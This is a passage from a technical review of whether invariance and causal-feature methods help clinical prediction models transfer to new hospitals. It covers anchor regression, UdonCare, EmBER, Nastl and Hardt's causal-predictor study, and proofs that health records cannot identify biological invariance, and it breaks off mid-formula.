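Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) had more data and more success in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*. They used nine intensive care databases from three continents, with 400,000 patients. They trained on six of the databases, holding back each in turn as a test. They used the other three, which they expected to be unusual, only for testing: a Chicago hospital network with sparser records, a Chinese children's hospital, and a Chinese group of patients with suspected infections.

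The researchers used linear anchor regression, with the database as the anchor, and a new version built from decision trees. The guarantee about worst-case shifts covers only the linear version. One task was to predict creatinine, a marker of kidney function, 24 hours ahead. With trees, the anchor penalty reduced the mean squared error by about 1% at four databases and about 3% at the children's hospital. With the linear version, it reduced the error by 1% to 3% at three databases.

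To judge whether such gains matter, the researchers calculated how many local patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model of its own. At several databases the anchor penalty roughly doubled that number, so a 1% gain can be worth having. But at the children's hospital, which had the largest percentage gain, the outside model was hardly worth using because a model trained on fewer than 100 local patients was already as good as the anchor models.

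These gains were measured at favourable values of γ, the strength of the penalty, which the researchers could identify only from results on the test hospitals. A developer could instead hold back each training database in turn and keep the γ that works best on average. This procedure typically chose values between 1 (ordinary training) and 4, which Londschien and colleagues consider too small for the three unusual databases. Knowing how different a new hospital is would not be enough to set γ either, because the best value for the linear version fell about tenfold when the researchers made a standard penalty on large weights ten times as strong.

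The penalty also helped on some databases when the anchor was the patient's ICD codes or even the patient's identity. ICD codes depend on what happened during the stay, so in theory they are not valid anchors. The researchers conclude that the method tolerates such violations. But part of the gain may have little to do with hospitals, because a penalty on each patient's average error mostly acts on differences between patients in the same hospital.

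A hospital with some records of its own can improve an outside model by refitting it on them. For five of the six training databases, the outside data were as useful as data from roughly 1,500 to 15,000 local patients. The outside data added nothing once a hospital had data from about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients.

### Larger gains from two new methods

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization*, report much larger improvements with a method called UdonCare, which needs no hospital labels. It cuts the tree of ICD codes into groups of related diseases, such as all types of heart failure, and treats these groups as environments. A network turns a patient's groups into a vector r. UdonCare then removes from the patient's representation p the part that points in the direction of r:

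h = p − (p·r / |r|²) r

It makes its prediction from the remainder, h. The table gives AUROCs for three of the tests.

| Test | Ordinary training | IRM | Best earlier method | UdonCare | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, privately insured patients (MIMIC-III) | 0.550 | 0.654 | 0.663 | 0.688 | 0.706 |
| Death, later years (MIMIC-IV) | 0.591 | 0.624 | 0.647 | 0.667 | 0.689 |
| Readmission, Midwest hospitals (eICU) | 0.513 | 0.583 | 0.602 | 0.621 | 0.693 |

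Only the last row concerns new hospitals. In that test, ordinary training barely beat chance, although Zhang and colleagues had found no loss in performance between regions of the same database. The two studies predicted different outcomes from different inputs, so both results could be correct. But the ordinary-training baseline looks weak in the other tests too. In the first row, all seven competing methods beat it by at least 0.08, including MLDG, which had no consistent advantage in the four-database study.

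Hu and colleagues gave every method the same type of network and used patients from the training group to choose the best version of each model, which is fair. They also varied two of UdonCare's own settings but describe no similar search for ordinary training. UdonCare's lead of about 0.02 over the best earlier method is therefore more believable than its lead of 0.08 to 0.14 over ordinary training.

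Even if the whole gain is real, it is unclear what UdonCare removes. Its environments are groups of diseases, and the method does not identify how an insurer codes or how a hospital orders tests. Subtracting what the disease groups have in common could remove clinical signal as easily as billing habits.

Slavutsky, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Robust Representation Learning with Empirical Bayes*, start from an explicit assumption about how hospitals differ. Each patient has a hidden state z. Hospitals differ in how common each state is, but a given state produces the same kinds of records and the same risk everywhere. Their method, EmBER, learns how to predict in each training environment. For a new patient it averages these predictions, giving more weight to environments where such a record would be typical:

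P(y | x) = Σₑ P(e | x) × P(y | x, e)

Here x is the record, y is the outcome, and e is the training environment. The method is called "empirical Bayes" because it estimates the distribution of z from the data instead of fixing it beforehand.

The clinical test used up to 15,000 intensive care patients from each of two public data sources. The models used data from the first 24 hours to predict whether sepsis would develop later in the stay. EmBER had an AUROC of 0.740, compared with 0.724 for IRM, 0.697 for both VREx and Fishr, and 0.692 for ordinary training. EmBER's lead over ordinary training was statistically significant, but its lead over IRM was not (p = 0.11).

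Each environment was a combination of data source and intensive care unit. The held-back group consisted of the patients from the first source whose unit was unrecorded. The training data included patients from that source's two named units, so the held-back group did not come from a new hospital system. The result therefore gives little evidence about transfer to a hospital absent from the training data.

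Tuning may also have favoured the invariance methods. The researchers tried five penalty strengths each for IRM, VREx and Fishr, but ran every method, including ordinary training, for 50 passes through the data at one fixed learning rate. Both the penalties and EmBER's restriction of z to a single number can reduce overfitting, whether or not they remove a spurious correlation. A fairer comparison would give ordinary training its own tuned protection against overfitting.

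EmBER's assumption allows for differences in case mix but not for the differences in testing and coding that cause many spurious correlations. If one unit measures lactate in every patient and another measures it only in patients who look very ill, the same hidden state produces different records. This matters here because the inputs included the share of missing values for each measurement.

### What a test must change

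An invariance method may show no improvement over ordinary training because it failed, or because there was nothing for it to correct in the test. According to Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, the non-causal correlations must reverse in the test environment, or become weak enough relative to noise, for a test to favor causal representations.

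A small change in the correlation is not enough, as the coloured digits show. If colour matched the label in 80% of the test images instead of 10%, the correlation would still be weaker than in training, but a model that uses colour would be more accurate than one that uses shape (80% against 75%). Likewise, a code that is less predictive at a new hospital may still be worth using.

In a follow-up, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) warn about a pattern found in many benchmarks called "accuracy on the line", in which models that are more accurate in the training environment are also more accurate in the new one. If the pattern is strong, using every available correlation improves accuracy in both environments, so the benchmark cannot show the benefit of dropping the spurious ones. They found this pattern in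 most of the leading datasets they examined.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will do well on any test set where most patients already have one, but fail on the untreated patients who need the diagnosis.

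A hospital-wide average can hide such patients. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of examples where models that were more accurate in training did worse. These groups sometimes made up more than half of the test set. Such a search will tend to find some groups by chance, but the researchers report that the groups were coherent in meaning. The corresponding check in the pneumonia data would be to report errors separately for patients with asthma.

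### Which clinical tests meet the condition

Of the health record tests, only those with planted signals clearly meet the condition, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately reversed the correlations. Invariance methods did somewhat better in those tests, but not enough to make the models safe to use. The plain regional split does not meet the condition because the oracles had no advantage.

The four-database and nine-database studies are harder to classify because neither measured whether any particular correlation reversed between hospitals. Accuracy clearly differed between hospitals, but sicker patients or sparser records could lower the accuracy of every method equally. Londschien and colleagues found that the databases differed much more in how hard they were to predict than in how much the anchor penalty helped. Comparing the weights or effects of individual features between hospitals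 would show whether there was a reversal to correct.

UdonCare's insurance split has a similar problem. Privately insured patients are generally younger than Medicare patients, so the split changes the case mix as well as the coding. EmBER's split is even less informative about hospital habits, because its test patients came from a data source that also supplied training data.

Feder and colleagues' test on clinical notes probably comes closest to meeting the condition without a planted signal, because other caregivers wrote the outside notes. Their method beat IRM there, but it relied on the researchers knowing where the spurious correlation came from.

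Natural interventions, such as a pandemic, could provide better tests, according to *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* For diagnosis codes, a change in payment or ownership might work better, since a pandemic also changes which diseases patients have. For example, researchers could use the records of Medicare patients whose risk scores rose after their doctors joined a corporate primary care practice. They could train models on records from before the change and test them on later ones, using deaths or laboratory results as outcomes so that the new coding would affect the inputs but not the labels.

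## Do models restricted to known causes hold up better in new places?

Invariance penalties brought only small and inconsistent gains on hospital data, perhaps because the models had to find the stable features themselves. Researchers can skip that step by keeping only the features they already believe to be causes. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested this approach on 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks, half of them about health, and found that it helped in none of them.

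### Sorting the features

Nastl and Hardt classified features using published research, official guidance and, for intensive care, a practitioner's advice. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly influences the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome influences the feature. A wider "arguably causal" set added features that plausibly influence the outcome, even if the outcome may also influence them.

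In the diabetes task, past smoking is causal. Body weight is only arguably causal, because obesity can lead to diabetes but insulin treatment can also add weight. High blood pressure and heart disease are "anti-causal", meaning diabetes raises the risk of them. The state where a person lives fits none of these groups.

| Outcome | Training group → test group | Causal features | Number of features: causal / arguably causal / all | Accuracy lost by a constant prediction (points) |
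|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | White people → other racial groups | education, past smoking, sex, marital status | 4 / 17 / 25 | 4.7 |
| High blood pressure | normal or low weight → overweight or obese | age, race, sex, past smoking, diabetes | 5 / 14 / 18 | 1.4 |
| High blood lead in children | better-off families → poorer families | age, sex, race, country of birth, survey year | 5 / 6 / 7 | 4.8 |
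| High use of care | public insurance → private insurance | 20, including age, education and paid sick leave | 20 / 129 / 218 | −4.0 (a gain) |
| Death in hospital | other insurance → Medicare | age, sex, ethnicity, height, weight | 5 / 1,445 / 7,491 | 3.9 |
| Intensive care stay over 3 days | other insurance → Medicare | age, sex, ethnicity, height, weight | 5 / 1,445 / 7,491 | 5.8 |
| Readmission of patients with diabetes | other admission routes → emergency room | age, sex, race, payer, admitting doctor's specialty | 5 / 42 / 46 | 7.8 |
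| Sepsis within 6 hours | first 47 hours in intensive care → later hours | age, sex, two unit indicators, time from hospital to intensive care admission | 5 / 39 / 40 | 6.4 |

The first four tasks use surveys, not health records, and none of the eight tasks tests a model at a new hospital. Depending on the task, the groups differ in race, weight, income, insurance, route of admission or time.

The causal sets also don't separate clinical signal from the care process. In the readmission task, the payer and the doctor's specialty count as causes. The features dropped from the arguably causal set are the type of admission and the numbers of laboratory tests, procedures and drugs. In the tasks on death and length of stay, the arguably causal set contains 20 vital signs and laboratory measurements. For each of 24 hours, it includes each measurement's average, whether staff took it and the time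 since they last did. Two-thirds of the resulting 1,440 features describe when staff measured something. The dropped features include platelet counts and troponin, which are informative about disease.

### What the wider feature sets added

For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained 12 or 23 types of model, with 50 settings per type. They chose the settings using a separate set of people from the training group. In all 16 tasks, models with all features had the highest accuracy (the share of correct predictions) in both the training and test groups, within the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal features came next. In 7 of the 16 tasks, models limited to the causal features mostly predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

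A less accurate model might still be worth having if it lost less accuracy in a new group, but the causal models usually didn't. In 7 tasks, the models with all features lost significantly less. The causal models lost less only when predicting death in hospital, because they predicted survival for everyone and so couldn't identify any patient at risk. In 15 tasks, the drop in accuracy was indistinguishable between models with arguably causal features and models with all features.

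In the diabetes task, the accuracies that Nastl and Hardt plot range from about 87% to 88% for White people and from 82% to 84% for other groups, so the choice of features changed accuracy by roughly one percentage point. The models lost between 4 and 5 points on transfer to the other groups. Always predicting "no diabetes" would lose 4.7 points, because diabetes is more common in those groups. Most of the models' loss therefore seems to come from this difference in prevalence, and no choice of features could have prevented that loss.

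For death in hospital, the plotted accuracies range from about 90% to 96% in the training group, but only from about 87% to 89% among Medicare patients. Using all the features still seems to have improved accuracy among Medicare patients, but only by about two points, compared with about six in the training group.

Adding features that are effects of the outcome also improved accuracy in the new group in all five tasks that had such features, including the diabetes and high blood pressure tasks. This fits the argument about the Alzheimer's biomarker, which is an effect of the disease but is reliably related to it.

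### Could the researchers have picked the wrong causes?

Nastl and Hardt also tried using algorithms instead of their own judgement to identify causes. Invariant causal prediction returned causes in only one of the six tasks where they could run it, and that task was not readmission. The PC algorithm, which infers which variables cause which from the associations that remain after accounting for other variables, returned causes in 4 of 14 tasks. FCI, a variant that allows for hidden variables, did so in 1 of 14. Both PC and FCI were too slow for the two tasks with 7,491 features.

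Diabetes was the only health task in which any of these algorithms labeled a feature as a cause. PC and FCI both gave that label to high blood pressure, which the researchers had classed as an effect. None of the feature sets the algorithms selected outperformed the arguably causal set.

The researchers also removed one causal feature at a time, added one feature at a time to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of features in each task except the two largest. Subsets clearly beat the full feature set in only one task, which concerns pupils' answers in an online learning program. The improvement came from dropping the skill that a question tests, which almost certainly affects whether a pupil answers correctly.

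These checks make it unlikely that one misplaced feature explains the result, but they cannot rule out a better selection, since 500 subsets are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. They also cannot correct for unrecorded causes.

One ablation gives reason for caution in applying the result to new hospitals. In the sepsis task, removing the label for the hospital that supplied each record lowered accuracy on the later hours. Nastl and Hardt suggest this is because hospitals serve populations with different risks. The label can help here because the training and test data come from the same hospitals, but a model would have learned nothing about the label of a hospital absent from the training data.

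### Were the "causal" features stable?

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) re-examines plots from Nastl and Hardt's appendix that show how much each feature's relation to the outcome changes between groups. It covers income, public insurance coverage and voting, three tasks with large gaps between the causal and full models. Several features labelled causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task, had some of the largest changes in their relation to the outcome, while for many non-causal features the relation barely changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt either misjudged some causes or lacked data on important confounders, and that the assumptions of causal generalization did not hold in the test.

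They illustrate the point with a simulation. In a simplified version, the outcome is y = x + s × r + noise, where x is the "causal" feature, r is the "non-causal" one, and s is 1 in the training data. x, r and the noise are independent with variance 1.

| Model | Squared error if s stays at 1 | Squared error if s becomes −1 |
|---|---|---|
| x only | 2 | 2 |
| x and r | 1 | 5 |

Using r is better until its relation to the outcome, y, reverses. But r helps generate y in the equation, so the example compares stable features with unstable ones, regardless of whether they are causal.

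The plots are also weaker evidence than they appear. Under invariance theory, the outcome's relation to its direct causes is guaranteed to be stable only when all of those causes are considered together. A single cause can relate differently to the outcome in two groups because the other causes are distributed differently, so a large change for race doesn't show that race was misclassified. None of the three plotted tasks is among the eight in the table.

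The disagreement is narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Nastl and Hardt say they dispute only how often the theory's assumptions hold in data like these, not the theory itself. Both sides accept that the causal models were less accurate.

### A code that stands in for frailty

An unrecorded cause can make a non-causal code useful for prediction. In the earlier example of hospitals A and B, frailty was missing from the record, but a code for a previous fall was more common among frail patients. Twenty percent of frail patients and 5% of others died, whether or not they had the code. Invariant causal prediction would reject the code.

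A developer who trains a model on hospital A might still want to use the falls code. A third, new hospital records falls mainly on a questionnaire given before planned operations. Few frail patients complete it, so 10% of frail patients and 60% of other patients have the code.

| Hospital | Frail patients | Deaths with the code | Deaths without it | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (training) | 20% | 14% | 6.5% | 8% |
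| B | 50% | 18% | 9.6% | 12.5% |
| C | 50% | 7% | 15% | 12.5% |

A model trained at hospital A without the code predicts 8% for everyone. With the code, it predicts 14% for patients who have the code and 6.5% for those who don't. At hospital B, the model with the code does better. It ranks patients in the right order, and its average prediction rises to 9.1%, closer to the true 12.5%, because more patients there have the code. The code partly captures the greater frailty of B's patients.

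At hospital C, the same model ranks the patients backwards. Frailty is as common and as dangerous as at B, but the code no longer indicates it. Whether to keep the code depends on how the new hospital records falls, and the training data from A contain no information about that.

### Shifts in hidden confounders

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues propose in *When Shift Happens* (2025) that differences like the one between A and B explain Nastl and Hardt's result. In their theory, an unrecorded confounder influences both the features and the outcome, and its distribution differs between environments. The relation between features and outcome is stable among people with the same value of the confounder, but because that value isn't recorded, there may be no stable relation for a model to find.

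In one simulation, the outcome rises with a feature in every environment, but a regression on the pooled data shows it falling. Adding summary statistics of each environment, such as the feature's mean, corrects the direction. Adding proxies, which are features that the hidden confounder influences, improves predictions further. The simulations assume that each proxy reflects the confounder in the same way everywhere. The fall code meets this assumption at A and B but not at C.

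Reddy and colleagues also present a theorem about predictive information, meaning how much information a prediction contains about the outcome. According to the theorem, this equals the information that the model's representation contains about the outcome within each environment, minus the part that the prediction doesn't use. They conclude that models should learn relationships specific to each environment instead of one invariant relationship.

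The theorem is false as stated. Suppose two equally large hospitals differ in a hidden confounder. At one, 60% of patients have a code, and 80% of those with it and 20% of those without it die. At the other, 40% have the code, and 20% of those with it and 80% of those without it die. The code is very informative about death within each hospital, but in the pooled data 56% of patients die with or without it. A prediction based only on the code therefore carries no information about death in the pooled data, yet the theorem implies that it carries a positive amount. The proof combines two inequalities that can both hold only if they are equalities. The example does support the more modest claim that knowing the environment can help.

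To show that hidden confounding is common in real data, the researchers estimated how much the relation between features and outcome varies across environments in eight of the tasks. Seven of the estimates are around 2 bits, but a yes-or-no outcome contains at most 1 bit of information, so those seven can't be right. Even correct estimates wouldn't show whether the variation came from a hidden confounder or from a change in treatment or coding.

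Their accuracy scores are more useful. These are averages over tasks from the same benchmark, measured on groups not used in training, with randomly chosen settings. XGBoost is a standard method that combines many small decision trees.

| Model | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
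| GroupDRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Every method did better with the arguably causal set than with the causal set. Adding the remaining features made little difference to XGBoost and slightly hurt three of the others. The scores are good evidence against selecting features very strictly, but not much evidence for using every available column.

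Reddy and colleagues report scores of 80.9% for an ordinary neural network and 65.5% for IRM across five tasks, using tuned settings. The scores were 61.8% and 50.9% for readmission, and 83.2% and 43.5% for diabetes. IRM's diabetes score had a standard deviation of 32 points across repetitions. Always predicting "no diabetes" would be right over 80% of the time, so IRM's training must have failed in some runs. It is also unclear which environments IRM compared, because Nastl and Hardt's version of the diabetes task has only one training group. In Nastl and Hardt's tests on eight other tasks, IRM typically did about as well as ordinary models limited to causal or arguably causal features. The 15-point gap in Reddy and colleagues' overall scores is therefore a poor estimate of how much performance is lost by requiring invariance.

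### Choosing with a few local patients

A hospital that can label some of its own patients does not have to decide in advance whether to restrict a model to known causes. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, use the example of skin cancer in two populations with different skin tones. A developer knows that one symptom looks different in the new population but is unsure about another. One model uses only the causes, and a second adds the uncertain symptom. The second model is likely to be better if that symptom is stable across the two populations.

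For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of local patients needed to choose between such models grows in proportion to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in their squared errors at the new site. If a difference of 0.1 takes about 50 patients to detect, a difference of 0.01 takes about 500. No method can reliably beat this rate, and achieving it also requires plenty of outside data and limits on how far the features shift. Causal knowledge is therefore most useful after a large shift, when the wrong model does much worse and a few local patients are enough to rule it out.

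### Worst cases and treatment decisions

Under shifts like those in the 16 tasks, a developer who keeps only well-established causes should expect worse predictions. This does not establish that a model that uses all the features is safe at every hospital, because each task has only one test group, and no one chose that group to break the correlations the model relies on.

The theoretical argument for causal features is about the worst case. Nastl and Hardt restate the guarantee that a model based on all the direct causes has the smallest possible maximum error when the other variables can shift without limit and the mechanism that produces the outcome stays fixed. The guarantee doesn't cover the model they tested, because age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight are far from all the causes of death in hospital. In their simulations, where the causes were known, causal features did better only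 when the shift was strong and changed only the effects of the outcome.

Sharp shifts do happen in hospitals. Nastl and Hardt cite work by Nestor and colleagues, who trained models on MIMIC-III records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. Accuracy fell significantly when the hospital changed its information system in 2008, but it fell much less when experts had first grouped different recordings of the same bodily quantity. This supports knowing what each column measures, but it would support causal selection only if the grouped quantities were also causes.

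Accuracy in a new group is even weaker evidence about treatment. Nastl and Hardt name the pneumonia case as a task where causal modelling may be needed. If the model were tested at another hospital that sends asthmatics straight to intensive care, its prediction that they are at low risk would appear correct. The error could only show up among asthmatics treated at home.

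## Can health records alone identify the causal features, even in principle?

In statistics, data identify a quantity if the data and the stated assumptions together allow only one value for it. If two explanations predict exactly the same data but imply different values for a quantity, the data do not identify it, and more data of the same kind will not help. For example, if someone measures only the sum of two numbers, more measurements will determine the sum but not the two numbers.

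The weak results of invariance methods could therefore come from poor methods or from a limit of the records. Shahin and colleagues prove that such a limit exists. Their work is theoretical and uses no patient data.

### Physiology, orders and hospitals

Their model contains these variables:

- E is the hospital.
- Z* is the patient's true physiological state, which nobody fully observes.
- S is 1 if staff performed a particular test and 0 if they did not.
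- V is the test's recorded value, which exists only if S = 1.
- Z is the representation that a fixed encoder computes from the record.
- Y is the outcome, such as death within 30 days.

The hospital influences Z* because hospitals admit different patients, and it influences S because hospitals have different ordering habits. Physiology influences whether doctors order the test, what the record contains, and whether the patient dies.

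It is an open question whether another arrow runs directly from the hospital to the outcome. Without one, patients in the same physiological state face the same risk at every hospital. Shahin and colleagues call this condition biological invariance. The name is slightly misleading, since the condition also fails when the biology is identical but one hospital treats patients better.

### Dividing a lactate value from the decision to measure it

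An analyst with records from one hospital might try to work out how much of a test's predictive value comes from the result and how much from the doctor's decision to order it. In an invented example, a hospital measures lactate in 200 of its 1,000 patients. Of the 100 with high lactate, 40 die, compared with 10 of the 100 with normal lactate. Of the 800 untested patients, whose lactate levels are unknown, 40 die. The table shows two possibilities for those unknown levels.

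| | Untested patients with high lactate | Untested patients with normal lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate is uninformative | 4 of 80 die | 36 of 720 die |
| Lactate is very informative | 39 of 47 die | 1 of 753 dies |

Both possibilities fit everything in the record. Shahin and colleagues derive the full range. Once the analyst knows who had the test, the information that lactate adds about death can lie anywhere between

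P(S=1) × I₁ and P(S=1) × I₁ + P(S=0) × H₀.

Here I₁ is the information that lactate carries about death among tested patients, and H₀ is the uncertainty about death among untested ones. In the example, the range is 0.018 to 0.247 bits. Narrowing it requires an assumption about the untested patients, for example that doctors' decisions to order the test did not depend on lactate, given the other recorded facts. That assumption is usually wrong, because doctors order the test when they suspect lactate is high.

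The analyst could ignore the unknown lactate levels and use the recorded values, entering −1 for untested patients. But each −1 records a doctor's decision not to test, like the zeros for missing urea tests in the pneumonia data. Suppose 25% of tested patients die, whatever their lactate level, and 5% of untested patients die. The lactate column then predicts death only because the −1s show which patients were not tested.

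Partial information decomposition splits the information two sources provide about an outcome into shared information, information unique to each source, and information available only from the combination. Applied to this column, it would classify all the information as shared between lactate and ordering, and none as unique to ordering. Shahin and colleagues prove that every standard version of the method gives this result, whatever the data.

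Other ways of handling the gaps do not help. Limiting the analysis to tested patients removes all variation in ordering, and filling the gaps with estimates makes the answer depend on how the estimates are made. Missingness indicators can still predict well, as the Leuven study showed, but their accuracy cannot be divided into a share due to the patient's physiology and a share due to the doctor's ordering.

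### Two hospitals, one set of deaths

The other strategy is to compare hospitals. Shahin and colleagues prove that patients with the same representation have the same risk at every hospital if three conditions hold:

- Biological invariance holds.
- The test itself does not change the outcome, given the patient's physiology and hospital.
- Patients with the same representation have the same mix of true physiological states at every hospital.

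If the risks differ, at least one condition is false, but the comparison does not show which. Their worked example uses two hospitals and a model that flags patients as high-risk, based mainly on lactate. Sepsis affects 30% of patients at hospital A and 70% at hospital B. The model fails to flag 10% of patients with sepsis and flags 10% of those without it. At both hospitals, 80% of patients with sepsis die, as do 20% of the others. The table gives the results for 1,000 patients per hospital. In each sum, the first number refers to patients with sepsis.

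| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 270 + 70 = 340 | 630 + 30 = 660 |
| Deaths among them | 216 + 14 = 230 (67.6%) | 504 + 6 = 510 (77.3%) |
| Unflagged patients | 30 + 630 = 660 | 70 + 270 = 340 |
| Deaths among them | 24 + 126 = 150 (22.7%) | 56 + 54 = 110 (32.4%) |

The death rate among flagged patients is 9.6 percentage points higher at hospital B than at hospital A, although patients in the same condition do equally well at both. The rates differ because about 79% of flagged patients at A have sepsis, compared with 95% at B.

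Now suppose instead that the flag is always right. Then 34% of patients at A and 66% at B have sepsis. Care is worse at B, where 77.3% of sepsis patients die, compared with 67.6% at A. Among patients without sepsis, 32.4% die at B and 22.7% at A. This explanation produces exactly the same numbers of flagged and unflagged deaths and survivors as the first. But for a patient with sepsis, moving from A to B would not change the risk of death under the first explanation, and would raise it by 9.6 points under the second.

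With about 340 flagged patients per hospital, an analyst would have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Records from millions of patients would let the analyst measure the gap more precisely, but would not show what causes it.

### Does the rival explanation need a perfect flag?

There are many explanations between the first and the second, and they don't require a flag based on lactate to be always right, which no clinician would believe. If the flag errs at a rate ε, the same in both directions and at both hospitals, then the share of patients with sepsis is (share flagged − ε)/(1 − 2ε), and the death rates follow from the observed counts. Shahin and colleagues work out the cases of 0% and 10%, and the same arithmetic gives the other two rows.

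| Error rate of the flag | Patients with sepsis (A, B) | Deaths with sepsis (A, B) | Deaths without sepsis (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34%, 66% | 67.6%, 77.3% | 22.7%, 32.4% |
| 5% | 32%, 68% | 72.8%, 78.5% | 21.5%, 27.2% |
| 10% | 30%, 70% | 80.0%, 80.0% | 20.0%, 20.0% |
| 15% | 27%, 73% | 91.1%, 81.8% | 18.2%, 8.9% |

All four rows fit the data perfectly. If the error rate is 5%, care is somewhat worse at B, but if it is 15%, care is clearly worse at A. The records therefore do not even show which hospital gives better care.

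Under biological invariance, a model with two physiological states has a gap exactly when physiology affects the outcome, case mix differs, and the representation loses information. All three conditions are normal in hospital data. For any larger finite number of states, Shahin and colleagues prove that a gap appears for almost all parameter values.

Even a flawless test of invariance would have this limit, so it is separate from IRM's own failures. With enough patients, such a test would reject the flag, as it would reject the fall code in the frailty example, even though the flag reflects disease and the hospitals give equally good care. Misreading the gap could also cause social harm. If B mainly served a poor population, an analyst might mistake worse care there for a biological difference, or mistake sicker patients for worse care.

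### When the hospitals agree

Agreement between hospitals is not conclusive either. Suppose half of the flagged patients at each hospital carry a resistant bacterium that the record does not mention. At one hospital, 50% of flagged patients die whether or not they carry it. The other hospital uses a different antibiotic, and 70% of carriers die, compared with 30% of non-carriers. Overall, 50% of flagged patients die at both hospitals, so the comparison finds no difference, even though carriers and non-carriers each face different risks at the two hospitals.

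Such exact cancellation would be a coincidence, and Shahin and colleagues accept that repeated agreement across many pairs of hospitals and many tests supports the three conditions taken together. But it would not take a great coincidence for partial cancellation to leave a gap too small to detect.

Biological invariance is not testable on its own. Nobody observes the physiological state, so an analyst can always define it broadly enough to include whatever determines who dies, and then knowing the hospital adds no information about who dies. The hypothesis becomes testable only when the analyst also commits to assumptions about how well the representation captures that state.

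### Tests that could settle it

Shahin and colleagues give two sets of conditions under which measured tests identify biological invariance. One set requires a test that captures all the physiology relevant to the outcome and that staff perform on every patient at every hospital with the same assay. In the sepsis example, a perfect test for sepsis would show that 30% of patients have it at one hospital and 70% at the other, that the flag is wrong 10% of the time, and that mortality is the same at both hospitals among patients with sepsis and among those without it.

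Hospitals run some blood tests, such as a complete blood count, on nearly every inpatient. This removes the selective ordering, but a blood count leaves out much of what determines survival. No perfect test exists for sepsis, which is one reason researchers use several definitions of it.

The other route uses two imperfect tests on every patient at two hospitals with different case mixes. The physiological state must have only two values, disease or no disease. Each test must beat chance and have the same error rates at both hospitals. Given the patient's true state and hospital, the two results and the outcome must be independent of one another. The six unknowns are the share of patients with the disease at each hospital and two error rates for each test. Each hospital supplies three independent proportions from the four combinations of results, so there are also six equations.

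For example, suppose two tests each miss 10% of sepsis cases and wrongly flag 10% of patients without sepsis, and that 30% of patients at A and 70% at B have sepsis. Both tests are positive in 25% of patients at A and 57% at B. If the first test were never wrong, the 34% of patients at A and 66% at B who test positive on it would be the true sepsis cases. But then the second test would have caught 74% of cases at A and 86% at B, which contradicts the assumption that it works equally well at both. With only the first test, the data could not have shown that it makes errors.

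These assumptions concern assays rather than hospital behaviour, so laboratory studies can support them, but they are hard to meet. White cell count and C-reactive protein, two common markers of infection, both rise after major surgery, so they tend to give false positives in the same patients. Sepsis also comes in degrees. If doctors order the tests selectively, the method can still work among the tested patients, but only if their case mix differs between hospitals, and selective ordering may remove that difference.

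### How far the result reaches

The theorem applies to any fixed encoder, however good, unless the encoder determines the physiology that matters for the outcome. Shahin and colleagues also assume that a patient in a given state has the same chance of a flag at every hospital. Hospitals with different ordering habits violate this assumption, but dropping it only adds more possible explanations.

Their assumption that a test does not change the outcome is more doubtful. Doctors often respond to a high lactate result with antibiotics and fluids, which can save the patient. Allowing for this would again add possible explanations, so it would not restore identification. It would also undermine the method that relies on two imperfect tests, because the outcome would then depend on the results as well as on the patient's true state. Deaths before the blood sample create a similar link between testing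 and outcome, so Shahin and colleagues count outcomes only from the end of the period in which staff could have done the test. The model also describes a single moment, whereas patients go through many rounds of testing and treatment.

The theorem concerns the yes-or-no question of whether the outcome mechanism is the same everywhere. Analysts can still put limits on how much the mechanism differs. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as partial identifiability, where data and assumptions narrow a quantity to an interval but don't determine its exact value. If a validation study put the flag's error rate between 5% and 10%, the table above would limit B's excess mortality among sepsis patients to between 0 and 5.8 points, a range a hospital could act on. The validation study would have to come from outside the routine records, as would an experiment that changes which patients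 doctors test.

### Theorems that do recover hidden causes

Another branch of research, causal representation learning, looks for conditions under which data do reveal hidden causes. It usually models a record as x = g(z), where g is an unknown function and the hidden variables z influence one another according to an unknown causal graph. Without further assumptions, the data do not determine z. For example, if z consists of the severity of a patient's illness and the thoroughness of the coding, their sum and difference can reproduce the record just as well, even though each mixes physiology with billing.

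Theorems in this field therefore rely on added assumptions that leave few alternatives. According to *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026), the best achievable result is usually to recover each variable in an unknown order and on an unknown scale. Weaker results recover only blocks of variables. Even a perfect method would return an unlabelled list, and someone with medical knowledge would have to work out which entry was severity.

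Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, use differences between environments to eliminate the mixtures. They prove that enough environments reveal the whole causal graph, and each hidden variable up to some mixing with its own direct causes. The environments may change many variables at once, and nobody has to know which ones. The number of environments needed is at least

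3n + 3m + t − 2s + 1,

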